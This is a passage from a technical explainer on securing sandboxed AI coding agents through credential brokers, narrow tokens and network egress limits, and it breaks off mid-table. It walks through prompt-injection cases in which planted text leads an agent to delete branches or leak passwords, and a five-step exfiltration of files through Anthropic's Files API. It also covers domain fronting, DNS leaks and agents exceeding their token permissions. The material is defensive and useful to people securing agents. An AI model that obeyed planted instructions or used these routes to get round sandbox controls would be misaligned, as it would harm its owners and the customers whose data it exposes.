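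*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) develops this idea into a broker that carries out fixed-form HTTP requests and certain SSH actions. An agent receives permission for a particular action, tied to its session so that nobody can replay it elsewhere. Jin and colleagues built a prototype and outlined a plan to evaluate it against prompt injection and misuse of tools and SSH.

A developer can combine these methods. The shop might redirect the harness's model calls, intercept Git's web traffic and write a tool for database queries.

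### How Docker, Vercel, Anthropic and OpenAI differ

| Product | Where the broker runs | How the owner limits a credential's use |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes (local) | The user's computer, outside the sandbox | Hosts and headers, and approval for third-party add-ons |
| Vercel Sandbox | The host of the virtual machine | Host, path, method, query and headers |
| Anthropic's vaults | Where requests leave the sandbox's network | Hosts, and header or body |
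| OpenAI's vaults | A network proxy outside the hosted sandbox | Exact host names |

Vercel's rules can be the most specific of the four. For example, the shop could attach its token only to requests that open pull requests in one repository. With Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults, the credential's own settings approve whole hosts, so the token's permissions matter more. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, also uses method and path rules, because code can misuse a token even on an approved host.

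Docker lets people extend a sandbox with packages called kits. If a kit doesn't come with Docker, the user has to approve each credential it requests and the hosts that may receive it. In an unattended run nobody can approve the request, so the sandbox starts without the credential. The task may fail as a result, but this is safer than approving the request automatically.

Anthropic's vaults have also removed some of the limits Managed Agents had on command-line tools in June. *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the owner can now register a key under the name of an environment variable and list the hosts that may receive it. Command-line tools from Notion, Sentry and several other companies work this way. Vaults still can't log in to AWS with the usual access keys, for reasons explained below.

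The products also differ in how quickly an owner can replace a credential after a suspected leak. Anthropic sessions that are already running pick up a new value without a restart, and so do existing local Docker sandboxes for the services on Docker's list. In OpenAI's service, an existing sandbox keeps the old credential, so the owner has to start a new session. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it.

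### The Git proxy of Claude Code on the web

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Git logs in to a proxy that holds the user's GitHub token. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced these sessions, the proxy also checks each request, for example to make sure Git pushes only to the branch configured for the session.

The proxy checked the branch as well as hiding the token. A broker that checks only the host can't distinguish an upload to a new branch from one that changes the branch a company deploys to its customers.

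That check no longer applies. Anthropic's current documentation says the proxy doesn't limit which branches an upload can update, and advises customers to set such limits in GitHub's branch protection rules. If the shop relied on the original description, a generated script might be able to change its main branch directly.

The proxy still applies these restrictions:

- Git can't delete branches or upload anything other than a branch. This rules out tags, which many projects use to trigger a release.
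- Requests to GitHub's programming interface work only for repositories attached to the session.
- The proxy rejects all requests to GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces.

GraphQL requests all go to the same address, so a proxy can't use the address to identify the repository. This would explain the rule, though Anthropic doesn't give it as the reason. The usual commands for pull requests and issues in GitHub's command-line program use GraphQL, so the shop's agent would have to use the built-in GitHub tools or the older interface instead.

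Users can also bypass the protection by accident if they put their own token in the GitHub token variable. Claude Code passes that token unchanged into the virtual machine, where generated code can read it. If they leave the variable empty and the proxy handles their login, commands receive the placeholder `proxy-injected` instead.

### Sixteen probes of one broker

Most descriptions of brokers come from the companies that make them, and few include tests. Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026, using their own account.

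The vault stores each credential in a "connector", which is bound to one service's address. Code in the sandbox receives only the connector's identifier. The researchers ran two experiments, the first with a single connector for FRED, a source of economic data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second with a single connector for GitHub.

The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance. A request to the connector's own service had to succeed (the positive control), and requests to other services had to arrive without the credential (the negative controls). Without the positive control, a sandbox with no internet connection would have passed most of the tests.

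| What the probes examined | Probes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the credential only for the connector's host | 5 | 5 |
| Process environment | 2 | 2 |
| Files and mounted secrets | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure to other hosts | 2 | 2 |
| Whether the code could see the credential | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud metadata services | 2 | 2 |
| Authorised use of a connector | 1 | 1 |

The GitHub connector passed its positive control, and searches of the sandbox found no secret. When the researchers inspected the request just before it left their program, it had no authentication header, so the vault must have added the header later.

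For the negative controls, the code called public services that repeat back the headers they receive. The replies contained no credential. A request for OpenAI's list of models failed because it wasn't authenticated, even with the GitHub connector attached, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub token there.

The FRED connector failed to log in because it was set up to send its key in a header, and FRED requires the key in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and no secret leaked. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't count against the 16 security results. It does show that a login can still fail with a centrally stored key if the broker sends the key in the wrong form.

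The failure also weakens the negative controls in the FRED experiment. The researchers never showed that this connector could add a credential to any request, so the credential's absence from other requests is weak evidence that the vault would have withheld it. The GitHub experiment is better evidence, because the same connector logged in to GitHub and sent no credential to the other hosts.

Kenney and colleagues call their sample small and purposive and don't present the study as a certification. They didn't repeat trials to measure variation or test the vault under many simultaneous requests. They also left several likely routes for a leak untested:

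- redirects from an approved host to another one;
- DNS rebinding, in which a host name starts to point to a different machine;
- the renewal of OAuth tokens;
- MCP sessions and browser tools;
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over.

The study also didn't examine how the vault encrypts its contents or separates one customer from another. An outsider would need access to the vault's internals to check either.

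The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying ratings for likelihood and impact. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker still uses whatever permissions the token has. These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the difference between the two threats is plausible.

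### Where brokers fail or do not fit

#### Services that send the secret back

A broker controls where a secret goes but not what the receiving service does with it. Debugging pages and some error messages repeat request headers, so a reply could bring the real token into the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues tested services that repeat headers, but only in cases where the service wasn't supposed to receive the credential.

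Some brokers search replies for the secret and mask it. Docker does this for custom secrets, recognising the original text and several common encodings. It can miss a secret that a service has split into pieces, and it doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSockets, which are long-lived two-way connections. If Docker's proxy receives a partial reply, or one with an encoding it can't process, it returns an error instead of passing the reply on.

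Varlock also masks secrets, but it lets through compressed replies and replies larger than 2 MB without checking them. A program in the sandbox can avoid the check by requesting compressed replies, so Varlock describes masking as an extra precaution and advises owners to approve only hosts they trust not to return the secret. Large services rarely return credentials in their replies, but an internal test server at the shop might.

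#### Logins that produce a new credential

Some services require a program to exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary token. A broker can protect the long-lived secret during the exchange but still let the temporary token into the sandbox with the reply. Anthropic's vaults replace values only in outgoing requests, so the token reaches the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

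Someone then has to replace the token each time it expires. LangSmith, the agent platform that Loganathan describes, automates this with a callback. If the proxy has no current credential for a host, it calls a server run by the customer, which returns the headers to add. The proxy caches them for a set time. If the customer's server fails or returns a malformed response, the proxy blocks the sandbox's request instead of sending it without credentials.

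A sandbox advertised as having a broker may still contain a readable credential. Docker, for example, handles OAuth logins for several agents on the user's computer and keeps the tokens there, but a kit can turn on a passthrough setting that delivers the real token to the sandbox. In August, Docker also warned that its proxy couldn't manage OAuth logins for third-party agents, so a user who logged in inside the sandbox would leave the real token there.

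#### Requests that the program has to sign

A placeholder works only if the program sends the secret exactly as it received it. With AWS's usual authentication method, the program uses the secret key and the details of each request to compute a signature, then sends the signature instead of the key. AWS makes the same calculation and compares the results. A program that has only a placeholder computes the wrong signature, and the broker can't fix it by swapping in the real key, because the placeholder doesn't appear in the request.

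For such cases, OpenAI suggests keeping the credential in the application and offering the operation as a tool. The harness can fetch the shop's logs, which are in AWS's cloud storage.

Programs that check a key's format when they start may reject a placeholder that doesn't match it. Varlock and Docker let the owner choose a placeholder that resembles a real key, which is usually enough to pass the check.

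#### Protocols other than HTTP

Vercel's firewall can allow an encrypted connection to a PostgreSQL database, but it can't add the password. If the shop wrote a rule to add it, the firewall would ignore that rule for database traffic, so a script would still need the real password.

Credential brokers can't always handle even web traffic. Varlock supports only HTTP/1.1 on hosts where it adds secrets, which rules out WebSockets and gRPC, a system many companies use for calls between their own services.

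Docker can share the user's SSH agent, the program that holds their SSH keys, with a sandbox. It does this by default for many sandboxes, so an owner who doesn't want generated code to use those keys has to turn sharing off.

#### Programs that bypass the broker

A program may ignore the proxy variables, in which case its requests never reach a broker that depends on them. It may also accept only certificates that its developer chose in advance, in which case it rejects the broker's certificate. In both cases the program has only a placeholder, so the login fails but the secret is not exposed.

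The greater danger is that an engineer who sees a failed login may put the real token in the sandbox to get the task working. It is worth testing the programs an agent needs before relying on a broker, and moving any that don't work with it behind a tool.

#### Products that broker only some credentials

A product can broker one kind of credential and put others directly in the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, a June 2026 page about its OpenShell software, says agents never see the real API keys. The page supports this for calls to a model, where OpenShell's router removes any credential the sandbox supplies and adds the real one outside the sandbox.

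The same page says that OpenShell's settings for services such as GitHub and GitLab inject environment variables into the sandbox, but it doesn't say whether these contain real tokens or placeholders. The firm guarantee covers model calls, so an owner should print the GitHub variable in a test sandbox before assuming that the guarantee also covers GitHub.

Claude Code's cloud environments distinguish "network secrets", which stay outside the virtual machine, from ordinary environment variables, which any command can read. A proxy adds network secrets to outgoing requests, but never to requests for the main public package registries or requests from the script that prepares the machine. A team that installs private packages from one of those registries may therefore have to supply a token that generated code can read.

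### Protecting the broker itself

A broker gathers credentials that might otherwise be spread over many machines. This makes them easier to replace and monitor, but anyone who breaks into the broker may get all of them at once. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for applications on its platform and advised affected users to replace them. The disclosure doesn't establish that intruders took or used every secret.

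Anthropic lists LiteLLM, the model gateway whose leaked master key let attackers steal GitHub tokens, as a ready-made proxy that can add credentials. The master key needed at least as much protection as everything it gave access to.

The broker therefore needs its own security boundary. Varlock's proxy runs under the same account as the agent unless the user adds a sandbox. Varlock warns that a determined agent could start a process outside the proxy's control and get the secrets directly from their source. Docker's proxy runs outside the sandbox and normally keeps secrets in the operating system's password store. On a Linux machine without such a store, it saves them in a file that any process with read permission can open.

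Docker can also run a command on the host to fetch a fresh token, for example from GitHub's command-line program. Generated code could alter a script that the command uses, as with commands excluded from Claude Code's sandbox. Docker therefore tells users to keep such scripts, and any settings they load, in folders the sandbox can't write to.

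## Limiting what generated code can do with the access it has

When a broker holds the shop's GitHub token, generated code can't copy it but can still use it to delete a branch or publish a release while the session runs. If the broker also handled a cloud or payment account, a script could rent expensive machines or place orders without having the key. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, a hands-on review from April 2026, concludes that Anthropic's vaults narrow the risk from theft of any token to misuse of the permissions an agent already has.

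### The confused deputy

Suppose an outsider plants a line in the shop's server log claiming that old release branches are causing the payment failures. The outsider has no account at the shop, and GitHub would refuse a request from them to delete a branch. But the agent reads the line, the model writes a script that deletes the branches, and the harness runs it. GitHub carries out the request because the token permits deletion.

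The agent is a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Kenney and colleagues take the term from earlier work by Hardy and apply it to any agent that has broad authority and accepts instructions from an untrusted source. GitHub can check which token came with a request but not what prompted the agent to make it.

The person giving the instructions may also be an insider. An employee who can't open the payments repository may be able to message an agent that can, and ask it for a summary of the code.

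Kenney and colleagues' full set of threat scores, out of a maximum of 25, suggests how much of this problem a broker leaves unsolved.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
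| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, so small differences between them mean little. But it makes sense that prompt injection and excessive permissions have the highest remaining scores. Prompt injection influences what the agent chooses to do, which doesn't depend on reading a secret. Kenney and colleagues write that these two threats "move least", but by their own scores this isn't true of prompt injection. Its score falls by about half, a larger drop than for log leaks or misconfigured connectors.

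### Five limits on one GitHub token

Suppose the shop's token never expires and can read, change and administer all of the shop's repositories. The shop then adds five limits, one on top of another.

| Limit | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write identities | Changes while the agent reads logs and code | Reading every repository, and changes during the upload |
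| One repository | Access to the other repositories | Everything the tokens permit in the payments repository |
| One-hour lifetime | Use of the tokens after the hour | Any damage done within the hour |
| Checks at the broker | Deletions, releases, changes to settings and uploads to the main branch | A harmful change on a new branch |
| Approval before merging | Unreviewed code in the main branch | Flaws that the reviewer misses |

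#### Separate identities for reading and writing

The agent spends most of its time reading and needs to write only at the end, so the shop can give it one read-only token and another that also lets it upload a branch and open a pull request. Kenney and colleagues recommend this separation. OpenAI applies it to the keys that manage its vaults, with one permission for listing vaults and another for creating, changing or deleting them.

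Two tokens are no safer than one if the broker will attach either to any request from the same sandbox, because a script can make a request that uses the write token. The shop has to withhold the write token until the fix is ready. It can then upload the fix from the harness, or from a second sandbox that receives only the finished change.

The owner normally has to set a token's permissions at the service that issues it. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, by the developer hi120ki, notes that Anthropic's vaults can't narrow an OAuth token's permissions. A Slack token that can read channels and post messages can still do both when it is stored in a vault. The owner can block the tool that posts messages, but the token still allows posting.

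A cloud role may also grant more access than the agent needs. AWS's sample policy for an execution role lets code read and write files in one storage area. The shop's agent only fetches logs, so its role could omit the write permission. Read access is still risky because a private repository may contain passwords in its history.

#### One repository, customer or user

Limiting both tokens to the payments repository protects the shop's other code, but it means issuing new tokens when a fault involves a second repository.

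Access can be limited by customer in a similar way. Suppose the shop also has a support agent answering a message from customer 1042. The agent might have a tool that takes a customer number and returns that customer's orders. If the message contains a hidden instruction to also look up customer 1043, the model can put that number in the tool call, and the database will return 1043's orders because the tool's password works for every customer.

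Ubl and Arora recommend giving the agent a tool that works only for the customer it is serving. The harness takes the number 1042 from the customer's login and fixes it before the model reads the message. The model can ask for "this customer's orders" but cannot name another customer. The harness must not take the number from the message, because an attacker could choose it.

The shop's fault-finding agent needs to see orders from many customers, but its tool could return only order numbers and payment errors, leaving out names and addresses.

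Limiting an agent's access according to who is using it addresses the case where an employee asks for code they don't have permission to open. AWS advises customers to give an execution role no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. If several people share an agent, that means its role should have no more privileges than the least-privileged person has.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for shared Slack channels, doesn't require this. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that Claude has its own accounts and that its permissions belong to the channel. A member who can't open a repository can therefore ask Claude to read it, if an administrator has given the channel access. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary, because several people may direct the agent at once and it may act long after they have logged off. The arrangement also keeps personal credentials out of shared channels.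 Administrators can still limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see.

Anthropic plans to add an option that checks both the channel's permissions and those of the person asking. HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* describes a similar rule in the company's Vault software that keeps delegated actions within both the user's and the agent's permissions. Such a rule would stop the employee but not the outsider. If the engineer who requested the investigation and the agent are both allowed to delete branches, the deletion passes both checks.

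#### Short lifetimes

A script can delete a branch in a second, so limiting a token to an hour doesn't prevent damage during the task. Expiry helps afterwards, for example if someone forgets to stop the session or the token leaks despite the broker.

Automatic renewal can undo much of this benefit. If the owner supplies a refresh token, Anthropic's vaults replace an OAuth access token when it expires. This keeps long tasks running, but the agent's access can then last as long as the session, even if each token expires quickly.

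The owner may therefore need to limit the session as well. AWS's *Feature support* describes such a limit in Claude Platform on AWS, the version of Anthropic's service that customers use through their AWS accounts. A session that runs on its own there ends unless it authenticates again every six hours.

#### Checks on method, path and content

Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary software, rather than the model, check each request before it goes out. The checks cover the request's host, method, path, format, customer and volume, and whether the user is entitled to make it. The shop's broker could let the agent open one pull request per session in the payments repository, while rejecting requests to delete things or change settings.

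Git pushes are harder to check because all pushes to a repository go to the same path, and the branch name is in the request body. The broker has to read the body to tell whether a push is going to a new branch or the main one. Alternatively, the shop can protect the main branch in GitHub's settings.

AWS lets customers apply different rules to agents and people. It marks requests that pass through its own MCP servers, and a customer's permission rules can refer to that mark. The shop could forbid deletions through those servers while allowing an engineer with the same role to delete files by hand. However, a script that obtained the role's credentials and called AWS directly would send requests without the mark.

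Fixed rules also can't check whether a permitted request fits the task. CaMeL, a research design that Kenney and colleagues cite, uses the user's own request to determine which actions and data flows to permit, and enforces those limits at each tool call. This suits requests with predictable steps but is harder to apply to one like "find out why payments are failing", where the next step depends on what the logs contain.

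Even with these checks, the script can upload harmful code to a new branch. If a server tests every new branch automatically, that code could read the server's credentials before a colleague has reviewed it. To prevent this, the shop should keep credentials out of tests of unreviewed branches.

#### Approval for selected actions

Kenney and colleagues would require a person's approval for these actions:

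- transfers and high-cost calls;
- deletions and changes to live systems;
- publication outside the company and bulk exports;
- changes to privileges.

The list of actions that need approval should be short, because people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. The approver also needs to see what will happen. A request to merge a particular pull request includes the exact changes, but it is hard to tell what a script will do from a request to run it.

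In Managed Agents, owners can set approval separately for each tool. In hi120ki's example, an agent can read pages in Notion, a note-taking service, without approval, but it needs approval to create them and can never delete them. Pluto Security found that tools from outside MCP servers waited for approval by default, while built-in tools, including the shell, ran without it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, owners have also been able since September to let Anthropic's server decide whether to run a call, deny it or pause for a person's approval.

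Requiring approval for a tool doesn't restrict other uses of the same access. If a Notion tool requires approval but the owner also makes a Notion key available in the sandbox through a placeholder, a script can create pages by calling Notion directly. The broker checks the host and adds the key, and nobody is asked to approve the call. The owner has to remove the direct route or apply equivalent checks to it.

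The shop already has a suitable approval step for the GitHub token, because a colleague reviews each pull request before merging it. The shop only has to make sure the agent's token can't approve or merge the change. The reviewer could still miss a subtle flaw, especially if the model's description of the change is convincing.

### The dispute over narrow tokens

In its account of the Managed Agents redesign, Anthropic argues against relying on narrow permissions. It calls them an obvious precaution but one that "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and adds that Claude is getting smarter.

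The post gives an example of such an assumption going out of date in another part of the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context, the text a model can process at once, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

AWS says limiting permissions is crucial when a model can generate arbitrary code. Kenney and colleagues treat minimum permissions as a requirement that a vault doesn't replace. Ubl and Arora want an agent's tools to be as narrow as possible.

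Anthropic's argument applies only to the permissions the owner has left in place. A token without write permission can't write, however capable the model is, unless the service has a flaw. But it is risky to assume that the remaining permissions are harmless.

In the Hugging Face incident, a role's narrow permissions stopped one agent from reading the cluster's secrets, but other agents combined ordinary user tokens with software flaws and got much further than expected from the tokens' permissions.

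A permission can also be broader than its name implies. Anthropic's *IAM actions for Claude Platform on AWS* lists ready-made policies, and the narrowest one for calling the model also lets its holder download files and read agents' sessions and memories. A customer who wants a key that can only call the model has to write a custom policy.

The two positions are largely compatible. Anthropic objects to narrowing a token's permissions instead of keeping the token out of the sandbox, and Kenney and colleagues object to the reverse. The shop can keep its token out of the sandbox and also limit the token's permissions. Anthropic's own *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* also offers short-lived credentials with limited permissions in place of permanent API keys.

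Advice still differs on how much access to grant at first. Anthropic's post on Claude Tag reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start and reduce it later. The same post advises starting in a few channels and adding access one deliberate grant at a time, which is closer to AWS's advice. Starting with narrow access is safer for an agent that reads text from strangers, because misuse may be the first sign that a permission was too broad.

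### Credentials shared across a workspace

Even a narrow, well-hidden token can be misused if the wrong person can direct an agent to use it. In April 2026, hi120ki reported that in Managed Agents, anyone with an API key for a workspace (a division of a customer's Anthropic account) could use every credential stored there.

In hi120ki's example, Alice and Bob each save a Notion token in their own vault. When Bob starts a session, he gives the ID of Alice's vault. The agent then works in Notion with Alice's permissions, and Bob can read and change her pages through it. Hiding the token from Bob doesn't prevent this, because he can do it without seeing the token.

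Whenever someone saved a credential, Anthropic's Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, displayed a warning that anyone with an API key for the workspace could use its vaults. Anthropic repeated this in its documentation in June and told customers to delete a vault or credential to revoke access.

The problem very probably still exists. In late November, Anthropic's documentation still described the caller choosing vaults by ID when starting a session. The release notes up to 9 November list no restriction on which users may use a vault. On Claude Platform on AWS, a customer can set rules for who may start sessions or manage vaults in a workspace. But those rules can't apply to anything smaller than a workspace, so they can't reserve one vault for Alice.

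Since July, Anthropic has let customers set an expiry date on new API keys, and since August it has let them create personal keys, which have the same permissions as their owner and stop working when the owner leaves the organisation. These changes make it easier to trace and end a person's access, but they don't separate the vaults within a workspace.

Customers can separate vaults by putting them in different workspaces. They can limit an API key to one workspace, but a personal key can work in every workspace its owner has access to, so they have to limit the owner's access too. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, an organisation can have at most 100 workspaces. That may be enough for a company that wants one per department, but not for a shop that wants one for each of its thousands of customers.

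For larger numbers of users, hi120ki recommends limiting Console access to administrators and giving everyone else a separate website where they log in and connect their own accounts. The website's server selects the matching vault whenever a user starts a session. hi120ki has published software that does this. The login determines the vault, as it does the support agent's customer number, so neither the user nor the model can change it.

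Generated code must not be able to reach the server's API key either. If an engineer keeps a key for the same workspace on a laptop, a script that steals it can run up the shop's bill and may also be able to start new sessions with any vault in the workspace, including vaults whose credentials were never on the laptop. The shop can prevent such sessions by keeping its vaults in a workspace that its engineers' everyday keys can't access.

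## Controlling where generated code can send data

A script that steals a key from a laptop has to read it and then send it somewhere the thief can collect it. Egress control targets the second step by restricting which outside destinations sandboxed code may contact. It matters most for credentials that the owner can't move out of the code's reach.

The shop's database password may have to stay in the sandbox because the tests need it. If the sandbox can connect only to that database, a malicious script can read the password but can't send it to anyone outside. The script could still alter orders while it runs, but an attacker couldn't use the password later from elsewhere. In Anthropic's test with the pasted prompt, blocking the outside address would have kept the AWS credentials from getting out.

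### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

According to *Sandboxing*, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's sandbox, a sandbox must limit both network and file access to be effective. Without network limits, code can send out any SSH key it can read. If the sandbox limits only network access, code can get around those limits by changing files that programs outside the sandbox use.

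A shell runs the commands in its configuration file whenever a developer opens a terminal. If a sandboxed script could add a line to that file, the line would later run outside the sandbox with the developer's full network access. Claude Code's sandbox blocks such changes by default, but an owner can undo this protection by making too many folders writable.

The project folder has to stay writable because the agent's job is to change it. An engineer who runs the changed code on an unrestricted laptop gives that code the laptop's network access, so the engineer should read the changes first.

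### What a firewall can check

When a script in the sandbox contacts GitHub, it goes through four steps:

1. It asks a DNS server, which translates names into numeric addresses, for the address of `api.github.com`.
2. It opens a connection to that address.
3. It starts to set up encryption and announces the host name it wants, normally in readable text.
4. It sends the request itself in encrypted form, including the token and any data.

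A firewall can apply an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) at the first three steps without decrypting traffic. Tuttle explains that Vercel's firewall filters DNS lookups, checks the numeric address and compares the announced name with the owner's list. If all three checks pass, the firewall normally lets the encrypted connection through.

Host names work better in rules for web services, because their addresses change and may be shared with unrelated sites. Address ranges work better for private networks and for connections where the program never sends a host name. Combining the two can cancel the protection. Vercel warns that allowing an address range lets code reach everything in that range, regardless of which names are listed. If the owner lists address ranges but no names, DNS lookups are also unrestricted.

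| What the firewall can read | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Destination address and amount of data | Yes | Yes |
| Host name announced at the start | Yes | Yes |
| Page or function requested | No | Yes |
| Token, and so the account in use | No | Yes |
| Contents of an upload | No | Yes, unless the code has disguised them |

Without decryption, an upload of the shop's fix to its own repository looks much like an upload of customers' records to a stranger's.

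The firewall also can't check the announced name against the encrypted request unless it decrypts the request. Many websites can share the same servers, so a program can announce one site and name another inside the encrypted request, which is known as domain fronting. Many hosting companies reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Vercel recommends allowing specific host names whose servers don't host anyone else's sites. An owner can also add a rule that makes the firewall decrypt each request and write the permitted name into it. Anthropic describes the same weakness in its own sandbox runtime and suggests a decrypting proxy for owners who need a stronger guarantee.

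#### Closing the other ways out

An allowlist enforced by a proxy works only if traffic can't avoid the proxy. In Anthropic's runtime, a connection to an outside host fails if it skips the proxy. For cloud machines, Anthropic describes a private network with no route to the internet, plus firewall rules that block everything except the proxy. Docker's *Network policies* describes a proxy for web traffic and a block on direct connections over other protocols. That block would stop a database client from connecting to an outside server, even if the owner wanted the connection.

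DNS lookups leave the sandbox, so the owner must restrict them too. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), AgentCore's "Sandbox" network mode let DNS queries out although AWS had advertised complete isolation, and AWS corrected this in April 2026.

Default settings differ between products. Vercel's sandboxes start with open internet access, as do those of E2B, another company that hosts sandboxes for agents (*Internet access*). An empty allowlist blocks everything at Vercel, but Tuttle's list of flaws that can defeat a sandbox includes an empty allowlist that lets everything through. Testing a network mode from inside the sandbox is safer than relying on its name. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to have no internet access.

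### Exceptions for registries, code hosts and the model provider

Blocking all outbound traffic would stop much of a coding agent's work, so owners commonly allow connections to package registries, code hosts and the model provider. Anyone can open an account with these services and upload data to it, so generated code could send data to an outsider's account at any of them.

#### Package registries

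Tuttle suggests allowing the registry during a trusted setup stage and removing access before generated code runs. Vercel's customers can change the rules without restarting the sandbox. The shop could do this as follows:

1. The harness starts a sandbox that can contact the registry and contains no secrets.
2. It installs the packages that the payment software needs.
3. It closes the network and checks that the change succeeded.
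4. It copies in the test password and runs the model's code.

The order matters because a malicious package could otherwise send out the password during installation, the stage that the shop regards as trusted.

If the task turns out to need another package partway through, the harness can repeat the setup in a fresh sandbox, or the shop can run its own copy of the registry that serves downloads but accepts no uploads. Tuttle also describes a proxy that scans package downloads and blocks those that fail a company's rules.

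A rule that permits only downloads doesn't fully prevent code from sending data out. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* includes an example that rejects every request except GET, the type a browser uses to fetch a page. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a web address can contain data, so code could still send a short secret, such as a password, to any server it can contact. The owner also needs a list of permitted destinations.

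#### Code hosts

Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let code send stolen data out. Anyone can create a GitHub repository, and a list of allowed host names can't be used to distinguish one repository from another. The shop's broker can prevent most of these leaks if it overwrites the login in every request and rejects requests involving any repository other than the payments one.

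#### The model provider

The harness has to contact the model provider, but generated code rarely needs to. If a team runs the two in separate environments, it can leave the provider off the generated code's allowlist. If they share a machine, the provider has to stay on the allowlist unless the proxy can tell their requests apart.

### The upload from Claude Cowork

The allowlist of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, included `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't function without Anthropic's own service. In its May 2026 account of containing Claude, Anthropic describes an attack through that address, which an outside party had disclosed to the company:

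1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key that the attacker controlled.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It used the attacker's key to call Anthropic's Files API, a function for uploading files.
4. Cowork's proxy checked the destination, found it on the allowlist and let the request through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

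Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine didn't stop the upload, because the attacker had supplied a key. Searching outgoing traffic for the user's secrets wouldn't have caught the upload either, unless the files contained some.

Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy rejects a key that arrives in a file. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address.

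The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, where it can compare each request with the token that Cowork issued for the session. Anthropic explains that its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program, so they can't detect that a key came from the wrong place. However, code that gained administrative control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. A proxy on the host would be harder for such code to reach, and could make the same comparison if it had the session's token.

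### Checking the account as well as the address

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the code can use every function at the permitted address. It had previously thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork's designers allowed access to Anthropic's API so that the agent could call the model, but this also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

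An allowlist should therefore check whose account a request uses as well as the address it goes to. For the shop, this means allowing GitHub only with the shop's token and the package registry only for downloads without a login.

AWS says in a statement reproduced by BeyondTrust that its storage service, S3, is the only service that code can reach in AgentCore's Sandbox mode. But S3 holds data for many customers, so the owner should also check which storage areas the code can write to. S3 can give each storage area its own host name, which lets a firewall allow the shop's area by name, but only a decrypting proxy can confirm that the request inside the connection is for the same area.

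Even checking the account doesn't control what an approved server does next. Anthropic advises owners who give an agent broad credentials for an allowed domain to make sure the agent can't use that domain to trigger other network requests. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers at the security company AIR had found a way past Vercel Sandbox's network filter through an approved server. Vercel had no patch at the time and doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. AIR had found no evidence of attacks when the article was published.

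### Leaks through the agent's own work

An agent can also leak a secret by doing what its owner set it up to do. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the shop's log to include "connection settings" with any fix, supposedly to help reviewers. The model writes a script that copies the database password into a settings file, and the harness commits the file and opens a pull request. The pull request goes to the right repository on GitHub and uses the shop's own token, so it passes every check on address and account.

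Data can leak without an attacker. To make a test realistic, a model might copy a few failed orders from the database, including customers' names and addresses, into the project's test data.

If the repository is private, everyone with access to it can now read the password, including contractors and any automated service that tests new branches. If it is public, anyone can read it. Review before merging is too late to prevent this, because the data leaves the sandbox when the agent uploads the branch. For a public project, the agent could upload the branch to a private copy first and have a person decide whether to publish it.

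The harness can also search each change for secrets before uploading it, but it can miss a secret that the code has encoded or split up, as can a decrypting proxy that searches uploads. The dependable remedy is to keep real passwords and customer records out of the environment where the agent prepares the fix and use a test database there instead.

Stolen data can also leave through an agent's normal output. For example, the shop's support agent replies to customers, so a stranger who plants an instruction in a message may receive the data in the reply. Blocking the sandbox's network access doesn't prevent this, because the harness sends the reply from outside the sandbox.

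The harness may have other connections, and the model can include anything the code prints in a call to another tool. In Claude Code, the tool that fetches web pages runs outside the sandbox and has separate permission rules for the domains it may contact. If an owner restricts shell commands but leaves the web tool open, the model can still send data out through it.

### Four policies for the shop's agent

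Suppose the shop's harness runs outside the sandbox and calls the model, fetches the logs and submits the database queries. Generated code inside the sandbox analyses the results, changes the payment software and runs the tests. The shop can choose among four network policies for that code.

| Policy | Work that the code can do | Leakage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Install any package, read any website and call any service | Anything the code can read can go to any address |
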